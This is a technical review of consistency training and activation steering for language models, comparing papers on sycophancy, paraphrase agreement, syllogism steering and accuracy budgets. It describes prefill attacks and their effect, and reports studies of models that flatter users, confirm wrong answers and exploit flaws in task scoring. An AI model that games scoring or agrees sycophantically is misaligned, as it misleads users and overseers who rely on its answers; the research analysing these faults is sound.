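Repeated rejection caused clearer failures. In this test, a user tells Gemma 3 27B up to 20 times that its answer is wrong, regardless of what the model answers, and its replies increasingly read as distressed. Another model rated each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, and the table counts replies rated 5 or more as frustrated.

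| Training | Frustrated at turn 20, everyday requests (%) | Frustrated at turn 20, puzzles (%) | Average rating, puzzles | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 89.3 | 4.50 | 78.6 |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 78.4 | 46.7 | 3.20 | 74.8 |
| BCT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.54 | 77.5 |
| ACT | 89.6 | 86.7 | 5.31 | 74.9 |
| Attention | 84.8 | 90.7 | 6.11 | 74.3 |
| MLP | 88.8 | 94.7 | 5.87 | 74.5 |

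BCT removed the frustration, but all three internal methods increased it on everyday requests and raised its average rating on puzzles. Ordinary instruction tuning also increased frustration on everyday requests, so fine-tuning in general may cause some of the harm there.

Gautam and colleagues attribute the internal methods' failure to the mismatch between the two prompts. The clean prompt contains only the original question, but the wrapped prompt is a long conversation, and most of its tokens have no counterpart in the clean one. Many different internal states could satisfy the methods' loss without making the replies calmer. BCT avoids this problem because it trains directly on a calm reply.

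MMLU fell by about 4 points under the internal methods and 1 point under BCT, although they write that no method measurably reduced general capability. The score before training seems to be Google's published one, so different test conditions may account for part of the drop. Instruction tuning with no consistency term in the loss lowered MMLU by about as much as the internal methods did.

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there. BCT eliminated the effect of these attacks on both models tested. The added words come after the prompt, so they don't change its hidden states, and the internal losses are zero from the start. Training on a loss of zero should not change the weights, yet ACT raised the extra compliance caused by the attack from 36 to 80 percentage points on Gemma 3 27B. On Llama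 3.1 8B, it barely changed the attack's effect but lowered MMLU from 59.4% to 50.6%. Something else in the procedure must have caused this damage.

### Do the methods change the model in the same way?

Gautam and colleagues argue that the three internal methods make nearly the same change to a model and that BCT makes a different one. They ran Gemma 3 4B on 300 sycophancy prompts before and after each kind of training, and averaged the change in the last prompt token's activations:

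Δ = average over prompts of [h_trained(x) − h_original(x)]

At layer 13, the changes from the three internal methods had an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the MLP output. The change from BCT had a similarity to them of about zero at that layer. In the MLP output at layer 28, its similarity to them was between −0.22 and −0.45, so it pointed partly in the opposite direction. The change from ordinary instruction tuning didn't share the three methods' common direction, which suggests the direction isn't just an effect of fine-tuning.

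Gautam and colleagues then tested whether this change affects answers by copying a single hidden state at layer 26 from the ACT-trained model into the original one. They used only prompts on which the original model repeated the user's wrong suggestion and the ACT-trained model answered correctly. Copying the state corrected the original model's answer on 78% of these prompts. Hidden states copied from the BCT-trained model had little effect.

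In another experiment, the researchers added a method's direction at one layer, then subtracted the whole resulting change from the residual stream at a later layer. The effect on the answer disappeared, but this was guaranteed, because the layers after that point get all their input from the residual stream. The result therefore adds little support to their conclusion that the residual stream carries the effect for all four methods.

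The evidence that the internal methods share a pathway is fairly good, at least for this one small model. Combining two of them gave no consistent improvement over the better one alone, which also fits a shared pathway. The evidence about BCT is weaker, because BCT had not reduced this model's sycophancy on MMLU, where the pull of a suggestion was 52.0 points before training and 52.4 after. If the comparison used that trained model, it may show only that unsuccessful training pointed in a different direction from successful training. A fairer test would use a BCT model that resists suggestions as well as the ACT model does.

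### Penalties for disagreement between rephrasings

BCT and ACT require one prompt to be identified as the clean one. When a question has several equally good wordings, none is an obvious standard. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the standard by a vote among the model's own answers to the different wordings.

Their method puts each question to the model in 4 to 15 wordings. If more than half lead to the same answer, that answer becomes the training target for all of them, and otherwise training skips the question. The loss for one question can have three parts:

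L = λ × (average of −log p(majority answer) over all wordings) + β × JSD(confident wordings) + w × (average KL from each other wording to the confident ones)

The first part trains the model to give the majority answer. The second makes the output probabilities more similar across the wordings where the model gives that answer most confidently, and the third moves the probabilities for the remaining wordings towards those. Hejabi and colleagues call this representation alignment, but the loss compares output probabilities, not hidden states.

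They tested the method on eleven classification datasets, with tasks such as choosing the right ending for a story. Agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a question get the same answer. For Qwen 2.5 3B, average agreement rose from 66.9% to 78.5% and average F1 from 47.5 to 56.5. For Llama 3.2 3B, agreement rose by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0. Both models became more consistent and more accurate without being trained on correct answers.

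Most of the improvement came from the majority vote. Training Qwen on the majority answer alone gave 78.5% agreement and an F1 of 55.9, so the two parts that align the wordings added nothing to agreement and 0.6 to F1. Swarm distillation, an older method that aligns the wordings without a vote, lowered average agreement by 0.4 points and raised F1 by 1.4.

Hejabi and colleagues also compared the trained model's own final-layer hidden states for different wordings of each question. The average cosine similarity between these states rose on ten of the eleven datasets, and by 0.04 on average across all eleven. So training on outputs can bring a model's internal states closer together, which Irpan and colleagues' measurements of BCT had left open. This result covers only the last layer just before the answer, where states and outputs are most closely tied.

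On one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the model still distinguished between questions with different answers, so its states had not become similar through losing that distinction. The distance between questions with the same answer fell from 0.022 to 0.018, while the distance between groups with different answers rose from 0.028 to 0.032.

Training on one dataset usually helped on others, with F1 rising in 74 of 80 combinations. All the tests were short classification tasks in English, so they don't show how the training affects longer answers. The models had only 3 billion parameters.

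A penalty for inconsistency doesn't always help, even where consistency is the main goal. Basu (2026), in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, trained a 22-million-parameter classifier to sort requests to a personal assistant, such as "Check email from Alice", so that the assistant could reuse a stored plan. If the classifier gives all email requests the same wrong label, the assistant can still find the right plan, so this is less harmful than giving them different labels.

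Adding a consistency penalty changed accuracy from 91.56% to 90.92% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%. Accuracy varied by about 1.5 points between runs, so the penalty had no detectable effect except to lengthen training from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds. On a harder benchmark with 20 categories, accuracy stayed at about 22%, but consistency fell from 66.5% to 58.8%. The second result deserves less weight because Basu elsewhere reports 55.3% accuracy for the same type of classifier on the same benchmark, so the experiments must have differed in some way.

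A half-point gain or loss from a consistency penalty in a single run could easily be noise. In *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, Graehl (2026) tried adding a middle layer's hidden states to the last layer's as input to a program that finds personal information. F1 rose by 1.6 points in the first run but fell by 0.3 when Graehl repeated the experiment.

### Should models be trained to agree with themselves?

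Despite these mixed results, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that self-consistency should become a general training goal. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, but some faults show up only when someone compares answers. For example, a reply that agrees with the user can look reasonable until the same model agrees with a user who holds the opposite view.

They propose a function φ that compares several questions and answers, and equals 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Training then maximises

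𝓛(θ) + λ × (average of φ)

where 𝓛 is the usual measure of performance on separate answers and λ sets how much consistency matters. The same formula covers paraphrases, which should get the same answer, and logically related statements, which should get suitably different ones. Pres and colleagues argue that checking whether two answers agree is easier than writing the right answer, so existing models could do much of the checking.

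Choosing the rule is difficult. Their example for factual consistency requires contradictory statements to get opposite answers. "Lyon is the capital of France" and "Nice is the capital of France" contradict each other, but both are false, so the rule as written would penalise a model for answering correctly.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy φ by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, much as models can satisfy a logical rule by denying its premise, so they keep 𝓛 in the formula. They also accept that consistency may reduce performance on tasks that need sensitivity to context, and leave open by how much. They don't want models to be perfectly consistent, but they think a model that explains its own behaviour consistently could be worth some loss of accuracy in high-stakes work.

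The deeper difficulty is that agreement is the same whether the shared answer is true or false. If V wordings of a question produce n_c votes for each answer c, Hejabi and colleagues' measure of agreement is

Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / (V(V − 1))

If ten wordings split seven to three, agreement is (42 + 6)/90 = 0.53. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. Training on the majority answer raises accuracy on that question from 70% to 100% if the seven are right, and lowers it from 30% to zero if the three are right. Agreement reaches 1 in both cases. Over many questions with this split, training raises average accuracy only if the majority is right more than half the time.

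Majority answers are often right, because a model's mistakes tend to vary with the wording while its knowledge doesn't. But the majority answer is wrong when the same cause leads the model to the same mistake in every wording. On a task that involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Qwen's agreement across wordings was 85.0% before training, but its F1 was only 11.5. Flip-Flop Consistency raised agreement to 87.0% and lowered F1 to 10.0. It also raised Llama's agreement from 59.5% to 65.1% and lowered its F1 from 35.4 to 29.8.

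Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether the same thing happens to faults in behaviour. They gave open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults, then applied one of seven kinds of consistency training and measured the fault again. The table shows the average change in the fault after ACT and BCT in models of up to 20 billion parameters, and the share of runs in which the fault became less common.

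| Fault | ACT, change (points) | ACT, runs improved (%) | BCT, change (points) | BCT, runs improved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −55.2 | 100 | −48.5 | 95 |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad advice | −17.2 | 95 | −17.5 | 95 |
| Relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | +9.5 | 30 | −13.2 | 70 |
| Confirming a user's wrong arithmetic | +18.8 | 10 | +10.0 | 35 |

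Consistency training greatly reduced the first two faults but tended to increase sycophancy. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. (BCT's result alone could be chance.)

Africa and Mani suggest that training removes behaviour that varies between prompts or samples and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while the attempts to exploit scoring took many forms. As support, they compare an 8-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one and find that the two models' answers differed about ten times as much for exploiting scoring as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because the comparison measures variation between two models rather than within one.

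The increase in sycophancy seems to contradict the results of Irpan and colleagues, who reduced it with the same two methods. Africa and Mani explain that Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually fine. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the clean answers used as targets were often sycophantic too. This explanation is incomplete, because a clean prompt such as "find the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21" contains no opinion to agree with, though a habit of praising the user could still carry over into the target.

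Africa and Mani ran a control experiment that helps separate the effect of seeking consistency from the effect of training a model on its own text. When they fine-tuned models on the models' own ordinary answers, without choosing or revising them, sycophancy fell by 0.7 points and exploitation of scoring fell by 7.1. Choosing the answer in which the model was most confident raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its drafts raised sycophancy by 7.8. The choosing and revising therefore seem to have made the models more sycophantic.

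The risk may be smaller for finished chatbots than for models still in development. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models that had not been trained to follow instructions, but lowered it by 0.2 points in the versions that had. Africa and Mani therefore recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing for harmful behaviour again afterwards. In a separate test, consistency training raised the average score for compliance with harmful requests from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale of 0 to 1. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

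## Steering activations towards abstract logic

ACT trains a model to have similar hidden states for two versions of a prompt. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to logic, but changes the hidden states while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. When the model reads an argument about dolphins or roses, the method steers its hidden states towards those it would have if the argument used letters instead. If this works, the model should judge the argument by its form alone, which is the most ambitious meaning of internal consistency.

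### The content effect

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. A valid syllogism can still have a false conclusion, as in "Everything with fins lives in the desert, and dolphins have fins, so dolphins live in the desert." The conclusion of "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is true, but the argument is invalid because things that aren't flowers, such as cats, also need water.

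Language models tend to reject the dolphin argument and accept the rose argument. This tendency is called the content effect, and people show it too. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that the effect was small on simple inferences but significant on syllogisms, for both people and models.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, examined the hidden states of Qwen and Gemma models to find out why models confuse the two. They computed a validity direction by taking the average state for arguments a model called valid and subtracting the average for those it called invalid. They computed a plausibility direction in the same way, from single statements the model called true or false. In two Qwen models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, compared with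 −0.17 to 0.13 between the validity direction and those for two control concepts. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in some late layers also reversed many of the models' judgments of validity. The researchers suspect that training texts contain too few valid arguments with false premises for models to learn the difference between validity and plausibility.

### From words to letters

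Maraia and colleagues paired each of 2,780 English syllogisms, in 24 logical forms, with a version that replaced its terms with letters, so that "All flowers need water" became "All X need Y". They ran both versions through the model and saved the last token's hidden state at five or six neighbouring layers near the middle.

A user's prompt comes without a lettered version, so something has to predict the hidden state that version would have produced. For each of the chosen layers, Maraia and colleagues trained a small neural network, called an Abstractor, to do this from the state for the original wording. The Abstractor predicts a direction d and a length m, and its training loss for each syllogism is

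L = [1 − cos(d, a⁺)] + 0.75 × max(0, cos(d, a⁻) − 0.2) + (m − ‖a⁺‖)²

Here a⁺ is the state for the lettered version. If the model misjudged that version, a⁺ comes instead from a similar lettered syllogism that has the same validity and that the model judged correctly. The state a⁻ comes from a lettered syllogism with the opposite validity. Minimizing the loss moves the prediction closer to a⁺ and further from a⁻.

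At run time the model reads the prompt twice. During the first reading, the Abstractors compute a target state â for each chosen layer. During the second, the program blends the target into the hidden state h of every token t in the syllogism:

h′_t = (1 − α_t) h_t + α_t â

The strength α_t rises steadily from 0 at the start of the syllogism to a maximum α at the last token. Maraia and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 1 and kept the best for each model, which was around 0.4 to 0.6.

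The blending happens at several layers in a row, so its effect compounds. With α = 0.5, each blend halves the weight of the last token's existing vector. After five layers, the vector from the first of them has a weight of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The rest comes from the targets and from whatever the layers added in between. Since the Abstractors learn to imitate states for letters, much of the information about roses and flowers in the last token's vector has probably been lost.

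### The scores

To measure success, Maraia and colleagues use bias-penalised accuracy. They split the syllogisms into those where validity and plausibility agree and those where they conflict. The difference in accuracy between the two groups is the belief gap, and

bias-penalised accuracy = accuracy × (1 − belief gap)

A model with 90% accuracy and a gap of 10 points scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

A model that gets every agreeing case right and half of the conflicting ones is 75% accurate, but the penalty for its 50-point gap reduces its bias-penalised accuracy to 37.5%. A program that always answers "valid" is right half the time in both groups, so it has no gap and scores 50%. Bias-penalised accuracy can therefore rise much more than plain accuracy. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Maraia and colleagues report gains of 43.0 points in bias-penalised accuracy and 15.2 in plain accuracy.

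The table gives the scores in English. The "letters" column shows how the unmodified model did on the lettered versions.

| Model | Unmodified (%) | Letters (%) | Steering (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Step-by-step prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8 | 83.2 | 95.4 | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 72.3 | 88.7 | 97.8 | 95.8 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 | 83.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.4 | 93.3 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 86.8 |
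| Mistral 7B | 30.2 | 85.0 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 34.3 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 63.9 | 84.5 | 97.6 | 96.3 | 76.2 |
| Average | 58.1 | 86.4 | 97.0 | 95.9 | 72.0 |

Steering brought every model above 95%. The table shows gains from 17.6 points for Gemma 3 to 65.9 for Mistral, although the paper's text gives a range of 16.5 to 43.0.

The text also describes steering as a substantial improvement on fine-tuning, which the table doesn't support. Fine-tuning did better on three of the six models and would have the higher average if Mistral were excluded. In other languages, steering has slightly higher published averages, but they cover six models, while those for fine-tuning cover only three. For those three models on the same split of the data, fine-tuning averaged 85.4% across six widely used languages and steering averaged 84.3%. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, fine-tuning averaged 66.9% and steering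 66.1%. Steering is still useful because it roughly matches fine-tuning here without changing the weights. The Abstractors were trained only on English, so their success in Russian and Chinese suggests that they learned something more general than English word patterns.

Steering's advantage over step-by-step reasoning is less certain, because the step-by-step prompt told the models to be concise and finish within a few sentences. Bertolazzi and colleagues got much better results from step-by-step prompting: Qwen 3 14B judged 96.7% of their syllogisms correctly, with almost no content effect. That corresponds to a bias-penalised accuracy of about 95%, compared with 83.1% in the table. The two studies used different syllogisms, but steering's lead on this model may be closer to 3 points than 15.

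Step-by-step reasoning also seems to work without separating validity from plausibility internally. Across the ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, the validity and plausibility directions overlapped about as much with step-by-step reasoning as without it. They measured this only at the last token before the answer, so they could have missed a separation earlier in the reasoning.

### Abstract logic or a planted verdict

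Rewriting the syllogisms in letters raised the average score from 58.1% to 86.4%, a gain nearly three quarters as large as that from steering. Steered accuracy was 4 to 17% higher than accuracy on letters across all six models, though the two should have been about the same if steering only moved the model towards its own state for the lettered version. Maraia and colleagues, who call accuracy on letters an upper bound, attribute the excess to a reduction in noise.

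A likelier explanation is that the Abstractors learned to recognise valid arguments. Their training used the correct verdicts to choose targets that the model had judged correctly and to push predictions away from the opposite class. A separate classifier could also predict validity from English hidden states with about 95% accuracy, so an Abstractor could compute the verdict itself and write it into the hidden state. The later layers would then only have to turn it into an output.

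In one experiment, they trained separate Abstractors for valid and invalid syllogisms and used the correct answer to decide which one to apply. Accuracy in the widely used languages rose to about 100%. They conclude that the transformation is sound and that the remaining errors come from telling valid arguments from invalid ones. But telling them apart is the whole task, so a method that was given the right answer and pushed the model towards it would score 100% even if it contained no logic.

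*Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* (Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026), a related paper by the same group, provides similar evidence. A linear probe first predicts whether the syllogism is valid, and that prediction determines how to steer. The simplest version moves the hidden state towards the average state for the predicted class. When the probe was correct, Mistral 7B answered correctly almost 100% of the time in every language, so the model mostly repeated the probe's prediction. Learned blending towards lettered versions did worse on Llama 3.1 8B, where one variant lowered English accuracy from 58.9% to 51.2%, while the simple method raised it to 87.4%. The six models in the table above do not include a Llama.

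The tests also can't rule out that the Abstractors memorised which forms are valid. Maraia and colleagues balanced the training and test sets by validity but don't report keeping any of the 24 forms out of training. Success in other languages doesn't rule out memorisation either, because the translated syllogisms have the same forms. A test on unseen forms would show whether the method works beyond the forms used in training.

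### One direction for every argument

In the earlier *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a single fixed direction instead of a trained network. They subtracted the average hidden state for wrong verdicts from the average for correct ones, then added the result to the last token's state with a strength α. The table shows four of the eight models they tested without examples in the prompt. Their content effect is the average, as a percentage, of two accuracy gaps, one between plausible and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid ones.

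| Model | Accuracy, before (%) | Accuracy, steered (%) | Content effect, before | Content effect, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2 | 73.6 | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 85.1 | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0 | 83.3 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9 | 89.9 | 5.4 | 1.0 |

Gemma became more consistent but slightly less accurate. On two other models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, no steering strength α gave a better balance of accuracy and content effect than no steering. Valentino and colleagues found why by varying α. Negative values generally made the models better at valid arguments, and positive values made them better at invalid ones. We would expect this if the direction largely shifts the model towards answering "valid" or "invalid".

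Their solution, K-CAST, chooses the sign of α separately for each argument. It finds the stored training-set states most similar to the argument's hidden state and steers according to whether most of them came from valid or invalid arguments. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6% on Llama 3.2 3B but stayed at 85.3% on Qwen 2.5 3B. As with the probe, the program itself classifies the argument as valid or invalid before it steers the model.

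Bertolazzi and colleagues tried another fixed direction, which doesn't depend on a verdict. They took the model's average hidden state while it judged validity, subtracted the average while it judged plausibility, and added 1.5 times the difference to its hidden states. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the accuracy gap between agreeing and conflicting cases shrank from 34.8 to 7.2 points, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. These figures imply that accuracy rose from about 64% to 79% on the conflicting cases and fell from 99% to about 86% on the agreeing cases. The gap therefore shrank largely because steering made the model worse on the agreeing cases. Its bias-penalised accuracy would still have risen from 53% to 76%.

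They report a much better result for Qwen 3 14B, with accuracy rising from 86.54% to 96.70%. But 96.70% is also their figure for step-by-step prompting on that model, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

### What steering costs on other tasks

Maraia and colleagues found that steering raised perplexity on ordinary web text by at most about 5% at the strengths they chose, and by more than 10% at strengths of 0.8 and above. They conclude that the method corrects reasoning without altering the models' ability to write.

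Their results on general knowledge look worse. They used MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, to compare factual subjects such as geography and biology with reasoning subjects such as formal logic and abstract algebra. They report that accuracy on factual subjects falls sharply as steering gets stronger, while accuracy on formal logic often holds up better. They show these losses only as curves on charts, with no figures in the text, so the losses are hard to compare with the gains.

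Maraia and colleagues had predicted that accuracy would fall on factual subjects, because the method suppresses content. Answering a question about rivers requires knowledge of rivers, but the Abstractor pulls the question's hidden state towards that of a syllogism about X and Y. More disappointingly, accuracy also fell on reasoning subjects, though by less on average, so better performance on syllogisms didn't bring better performance on formal logic in general.

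Valentino and colleagues report that their fixed direction raised English perplexity by 2.0% for Llama 3.2 1B, 4.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 8.6% for Gemma 2 9B, and raised Gemma's Chinese perplexity by 12.3%. They also tested two other kinds of reasoning with ProntoQA, which asks for deductions from several premises, and Rulebreakers, which contains cases where strict logic and sensible inference differ.

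| Model | ProntoQA, before (%) | ProntoQA, steered (%) | Rulebreakers, before (%) | Rulebreakers, steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6 | 53.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2 | 52.2 | 92.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.6 | 56.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

Steering reduced Gemma's content effect on syllogisms by only 6.5 points, and it lowered Gemma's score by 10 points on ProntoQA, which tests the ability that steering was meant to improve. General losses from steering depend heavily on how far it moves the hidden states, but for Gemma, even the strength that worked best on syllogisms reduced its accuracy elsewhere.

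### Switching it off

Maraia and colleagues reply that steering leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can turn it off for tasks that don't need it. This is an advantage over fine-tuning, but it requires knowing which inputs are logic problems. A researcher running a benchmark knows this in advance, but a chatbot would need a program to decide whether each message is a logic problem.

None of these papers tests such a program. K-CAST and the probe classify arguments as valid or invalid, and both are designed for inputs that are arguments. K-CAST has no option for "neither", so it would also steer the model on other text, such as a recipe. CAST, the older method that Valentino and colleagues adapted, steers the model only when its hidden state resembles those produced by a chosen type of input. It could probably learn to detect syllogisms.

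If logic problems were rare, even a good detector could turn on steering more often for other messages than for logic problems. Suppose 10 in 1,000 messages are syllogisms, and the detector catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of everything else. It would turn on steering for about 10 syllogisms and 20 other messages, so two thirds of the steered messages would not be syllogisms.

Many real questions also require both logic and knowledge. A doctor might ask whether a patient on a certain drug should avoid grapefruit, given that everyone on that drug should. The model has to draw the conclusion from the rule and also check whether the rule is true. Steering that suppresses content could improve the inference but make the model worse at checking the rule, and switching the steering off would do the reverse.

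For textbook syllogisms, which a program can recognise easily, simpler methods work at least as well as steering. The 2026 round of SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, included a contest on the content effect. Its score divides accuracy by a penalty that grows with the content effect, so 100 means no errors and no bias (*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026). Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored 100 on the English task with a system that converts each syllogism into its standard form and looks it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on syllogisms with placeholders in place of real terms, and reached 96.3% accuracy. Chowdhury, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026), in *AbstractReasoner at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, compared steering with prompting, symbols and fine-tuning, and got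 their best result by fine-tuning on worked reasoning and symbolic versions of the syllogisms.

Where a detector could safely turn steering on, it could instead send the problem to a parser. Steering would be more valuable on loosely worded arguments that a parser can't handle, but Maraia and colleagues tested it only on syllogisms built from templates.

### Changing the logic and keeping the content

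In *Content-free Logical Modification of Large Language Model*, Wu, Bu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the damage to content by splitting each hidden state in two. Their Logic Control Framework uses one small network to extract a content vector c, another to extract a logic vector r, and a third, the decoder, to rebuild the hidden state from both. The training data were 540 fallacious conclusions and 540 valid ones, matched by subject.

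To separate logic from content, training makes the decoder rebuild the state for a valid conclusion from that conclusion's logic vector and the content vector of the matching fallacy. This works only if the content vector carries no information about validity. Another part of the loss groups the logic vectors of valid samples together and separates them from those of fallacies.

While the model runs, the program shifts only the logic vector, by the difference between the average valid and average invalid ones. It then moves the original state h a fixed distance η towards the rebuilt state:

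r′ = r + (average valid r − average invalid r)

D = Decoder(c, r′) − h

h′ = h + η × D / ‖D‖

This method keeps the subject matter in its target, unlike an Abstractor. Wu and colleagues applied it at the ten attention or MLP layers where valid and invalid samples were easiest to tell apart. They tested six open models of about 6 to 8 billion parameters on everyday arguments containing 12 kinds of fallacy.

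When the models had to pick the valid conclusion from four options, accuracy rose by 16 to 27 points. When they wrote their own conclusions, the measured gain depended on which model judged them. The share of valid conclusions rose by 31 points on average when judged by a Llama 2 model trained to spot the 12 fallacies, but by only 7 when judged by GPT-4. Wu and colleagues trust their Llama 2 judge more because it was right over 90% of the time in a manual check, compared with 80% for GPT-4 in earlier work. But the Llama 2 judge was trained on the same collection of fallacies as the method it was evaluating, so it may have given higher scores to features particular to that collection.

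The evidence that steering preserves content is weak. Perplexity fell for all six models, for example from 21.1 to 12.1 for Llama 2, but Wu and colleagues measured it as part of the conclusion-writing task, where stock phrases would also lower it. Removing the content network reduced the share of valid conclusions from 96.6% to 82.8%, which shows that the network helps with validity but is little evidence that it preserves content. They did not test general knowledge, so how steering affects accuracy on ordinary inputs is unknown.

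Wu and colleagues' examples suggest that the models often avoided fallacies by claiming less. Given the premise that many people think a garden needs watering, Llama 2 originally concluded that it does. After steering, it answered that the garden might need watering but that this wasn't certain. The second answer is more logical, because the popularity of a belief doesn't prove it. In another example, the premises were that gardeners say flowers don't stay open forever and that gardeners are experts on flowers. When steered towards logic, the model replied that the gardeners' claim might not be universally true. When the steering was reversed to make the model less logical, it correctly answered that flowers don't stay open forever.

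## How far activations can be pushed before ordinary accuracy falls

Researchers who steered models towards logic mostly chose the strength that worked best on syllogisms and checked afterwards what else had changed. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) first set a limit on how much accuracy a model may lose, then looked for the strongest steering within that limit. The paper's seven target behaviours include sycophancy, refusing requests and making things up, but not logical reasoning. Still, the intervention is very similar to the fixed direction that Valentino and colleagues used on syllogisms, and Raj measured the loss of accuracy more carefully than they did.

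### A budget for lost accuracy

Raj used contrastive activation addition (CAA). It starts with many questions, each paired with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. The program runs the model on both versions and records the hidden state at the answer, h⁺ for the first and h⁻ for the second. The steering direction is the average difference over N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

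Both versions contain the same question, so its subject matter largely cancels out, leaving whatever the answers that show the behaviour have in common. The program steers the model by adding αv to the hidden states at one layer while the model writes its reply.

Raj tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj picked the layer where steering changed the behaviour most, and then tried values of α from −2 to 2. A value was allowed only if it met a loss budget ε on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage). The condition was

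lower 95% confidence bound of (steered accuracy − unsteered accuracy) ≥ −ε

with ε set to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj kept the allowed value with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if no other value qualified. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 settings per budget. A setting counted as usable if, on fresh questions, it still changed the behaviour and still met the budget.

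| Budget (points) | Nonzero settings, of 56 | Usable | Usable, share of nonzero (%) | Usable, share of all 56 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 | 37.5 | 16.1 |
| 3 | 55 | 40 | 72.7 | 71.4 |
| 5 | 56 | 43 | 76.8 | 76.8 |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 nonzero settings still changed the behaviour on fresh questions, but only 9 kept the accuracy loss within 1 point.

Some of these failures are probably due to statistical noise. Suppose steering changes 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The true loss is zero, but the standard error is √(0.04/1500), or about 0.5 points. The confidence interval therefore reaches about 1 point below the measured change, and the setting would fail a 1-point limit on accuracy loss about half the time. Raj acknowledges that wide intervals may explain part of the low figure.

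Raj also checked that the learned directions mattered by replacing them with three kinds of control: a random direction of the same length, a direction learned from the same pairs with their labels randomly swapped, and a random direction scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real one did. The real directions moved the probability of the target answer by 12.4 points on average, while all the controls stayed near zero. This comparison covers only the gain in behaviour, and a random push of the same size might reduce accuracy just as much. It's therefore unclear how much of the accuracy loss comes from the change in behaviour and how much from disturbing the hidden states at all.

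### Losses outside the budget

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on tasks the budget didn't cover. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, more than three times the loss allowed on the benchmarks the budget did cover. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. However, the GSM8K test used only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 settings individually showed a clear drop.

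One likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer takes a single prediction, while a GSM8K solution takes many, with the steering vector added throughout. If a solution has ten steps and steering makes each step 1% less likely to be right, the whole solution is right about 10% less often. Errors would accumulate in the same way in a long written argument.

Multiple-choice tests also missed faults in free-form replies. Raj's steering raised or lowered sycophancy as intended, depending on its direction, but hallucination increased slightly in both directions. Some of Llama 3.1's steered replies had not ended after 4,096 tokens.

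### Steering compared with prompting

A loss of a few points might be acceptable if nothing else could do the same job with a smaller loss, but often a prompt can. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (October 2026) compared 23 methods of making Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, express a given concept in their replies. They tested 500 concepts, and a language model rated each reply's expression of the concept from 0 to 2. They also tracked eleven side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance to the user's request, MMLU, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. They divided each loss by the range of its scale and averaged the eleven results.

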